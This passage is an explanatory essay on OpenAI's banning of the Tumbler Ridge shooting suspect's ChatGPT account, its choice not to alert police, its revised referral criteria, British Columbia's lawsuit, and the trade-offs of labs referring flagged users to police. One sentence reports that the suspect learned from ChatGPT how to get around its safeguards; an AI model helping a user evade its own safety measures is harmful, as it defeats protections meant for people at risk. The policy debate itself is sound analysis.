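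OpenAI had banned the suspect's ChatGPT account in June 2025. Its vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), described the sequence in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. An automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who considered whether to ban it and whether to tell the police. They banned it but found no "credible and imminent planning" that met OpenAI's threshold for a referral. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by CGTN (2026), employees had debated the decision, and the conversations described violent scenarios.

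OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after the shooting, according to a company statement in Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*. The police confirmed this in the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*.

OpenAI found the suspect's first account more than seven months before the attack, and people at the company read the conversations. Detection failed only with the second account. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but it did not discover the second account until after the suspect's name became public. It then gave that account to the police.

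O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had changed its referral criteria with advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. Reviewers no longer expect a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before treating the risk as imminent. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June. O'Leary's letter dated the work with the experts to "several months ago", so OpenAI seems to have begun revising its criteria before the shooting. Applying new criteria to recent bans as well as new cases might have led a reviewer to look at this account again. It would also take fairly little work, because reviewers have already narrowed the accounts down.

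In the letter, OpenAI also promised to set up a direct contact point for Canadian police, as ministers had requested, improve its detection of returning users, and periodically reassess the thresholds at which its systems flag possible violence. It also said it would direct distressed users to local helplines.

Governments have since applied pressure through the courts and in public. In September 2026, British Columbia sued OpenAI in California for failing to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). The province also alleges that OpenAI never delivered the safety reforms it promised. Later that month, a journalist published some of the suspect's conversations and reported that she had learned from ChatGPT how to get around its safeguards. The federal government said the report raised "serious questions" about OpenAI,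 according to Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*. Neither the contact point, which OpenAI committed to at ministers' request, nor the lawsuit, which concerns past conduct, creates a general legal duty to report dangerous users.

### Should labs refer more people to the police?

The main argument for referring more flagged users to the police is that a lab can do little by itself. After it bans someone, it loses sight of them unless it recognises their next account. It sees only the conversations, while the police may know about weapons, earlier threats or a worried family, and can visit the person. Someone planning an attack may never type the date or the target, so a lab that waits for those details may not learn of the plan until after the attack.

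Tumbler Ridge is weaker evidence for a lower threshold than it first appears, since the case drew attention only because a shooting followed. OpenAI may have banned many people who had similar conversations and never hurt anyone. A police visit in June also might not have prevented the shooting the following February. To judge the threshold, outsiders would need to know how many accounts come close to it and what later happens to their users.

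All monitoring intrudes on users' privacy, even if no one calls the police. People tell chatbots about illnesses, marriages and fantasies that they would never post on a social network. Classifiers have to scan all these conversations to find a few dangerous ones, and strangers will read some innocent users' conversations. Thieves could steal the stored conversations, and a system built to detect violence could later be used to search for political dissent. Referring a user to the police intrudes further, because it gives private conversations to people who can arrest the user, perhaps without a judge first approving the disclosure.

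Supporters of referral can reply that OpenAI already scans for threats and that its employees had already read the suspect's conversations, so keeping the police out would not have restored the suspect's privacy. A referral could also contain only the passages that show the danger, and a lab could publish how many referrals it makes. These points answer much of the objection to an individual referral, but not the objection to scanning everyone. Whether scanning everyone is justified depends on how much harm it prevents, and on how strictly the company limits who may read conversations and how long it keeps them.

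The reply also holds only if the police can be trusted with the information. OpenAI's investigators have described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement whose documents recorded campaigns against dissidents. A lab that referred threatening language to the local police in every country would sometimes be reporting a government's critics to that government. Referral rules therefore have to differ by country, and in some countries a lab may be right to refer almost no one.

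Reviewers can confirm what a user wrote, but they can't know whether the user will act on it. Suppose 1,000 people a year write something that reviewers find seriously worrying, and two of them would go on to attack someone. If the lab refers all 1,000 to the police, officers will contact 998 people who would not have attacked anyone. Some would be writers or angry teenagers. For a person in a mental health crisis, an unexpected visit from armed officers can itself be dangerous.

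The reply is that a referral only asks police to look into something. If they can rule out most cases by checking their records or making a phone call, 998 mistaken referrals may be acceptable for a chance to stop two attacks. This depends on how the police respond, which the lab can't control. Large numbers of weak referrals could also make the strong ones harder to find, just as false flags make real abusers harder to find in a lab's own review queue. A lab therefore needs a second check before a referral even more than before a ban. OpenAI uses mental health and behavioural experts in difficult cases, which is a reasonable form of this check because they know things an ordinary content reviewer doesn't.

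Referring users to the police may deter people from seeking help. Someone with violent or suicidal thoughts may confide in a chatbot because nobody else will find out. If users believe that an honest answer could lead to a police visit, some will say nothing, and others will switch to a model running on their own computer, where no company can intervene. The lab would then lose both the warning and the chance to direct them to a helpline. The number of people who would react this way is unknown, and may depend more on news stories about referrals than on the written policy.

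Therapists keep what patients tell them confidential, but in many places they may, or must, act on a serious threat to someone else, and people still go to therapy. A lab could likewise explain in plain language that describing a violent thought will not lead to a referral, but that a credible threat to a particular person or place may. The comparison is limited because a therapist knows the patient and can discuss the danger with them before calling anyone.

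OpenAI's new criteria make such a promise harder to keep. The old threshold was narrow, but a user could have understood it. Because the new one no longer requires a target, means or timing, OpenAI can catch more people like the Tumbler Ridge suspect, but someone in distress has less idea of what they can safely say. OpenAI could reduce that uncertainty by publishing anonymised examples of cases it did and did not refer.
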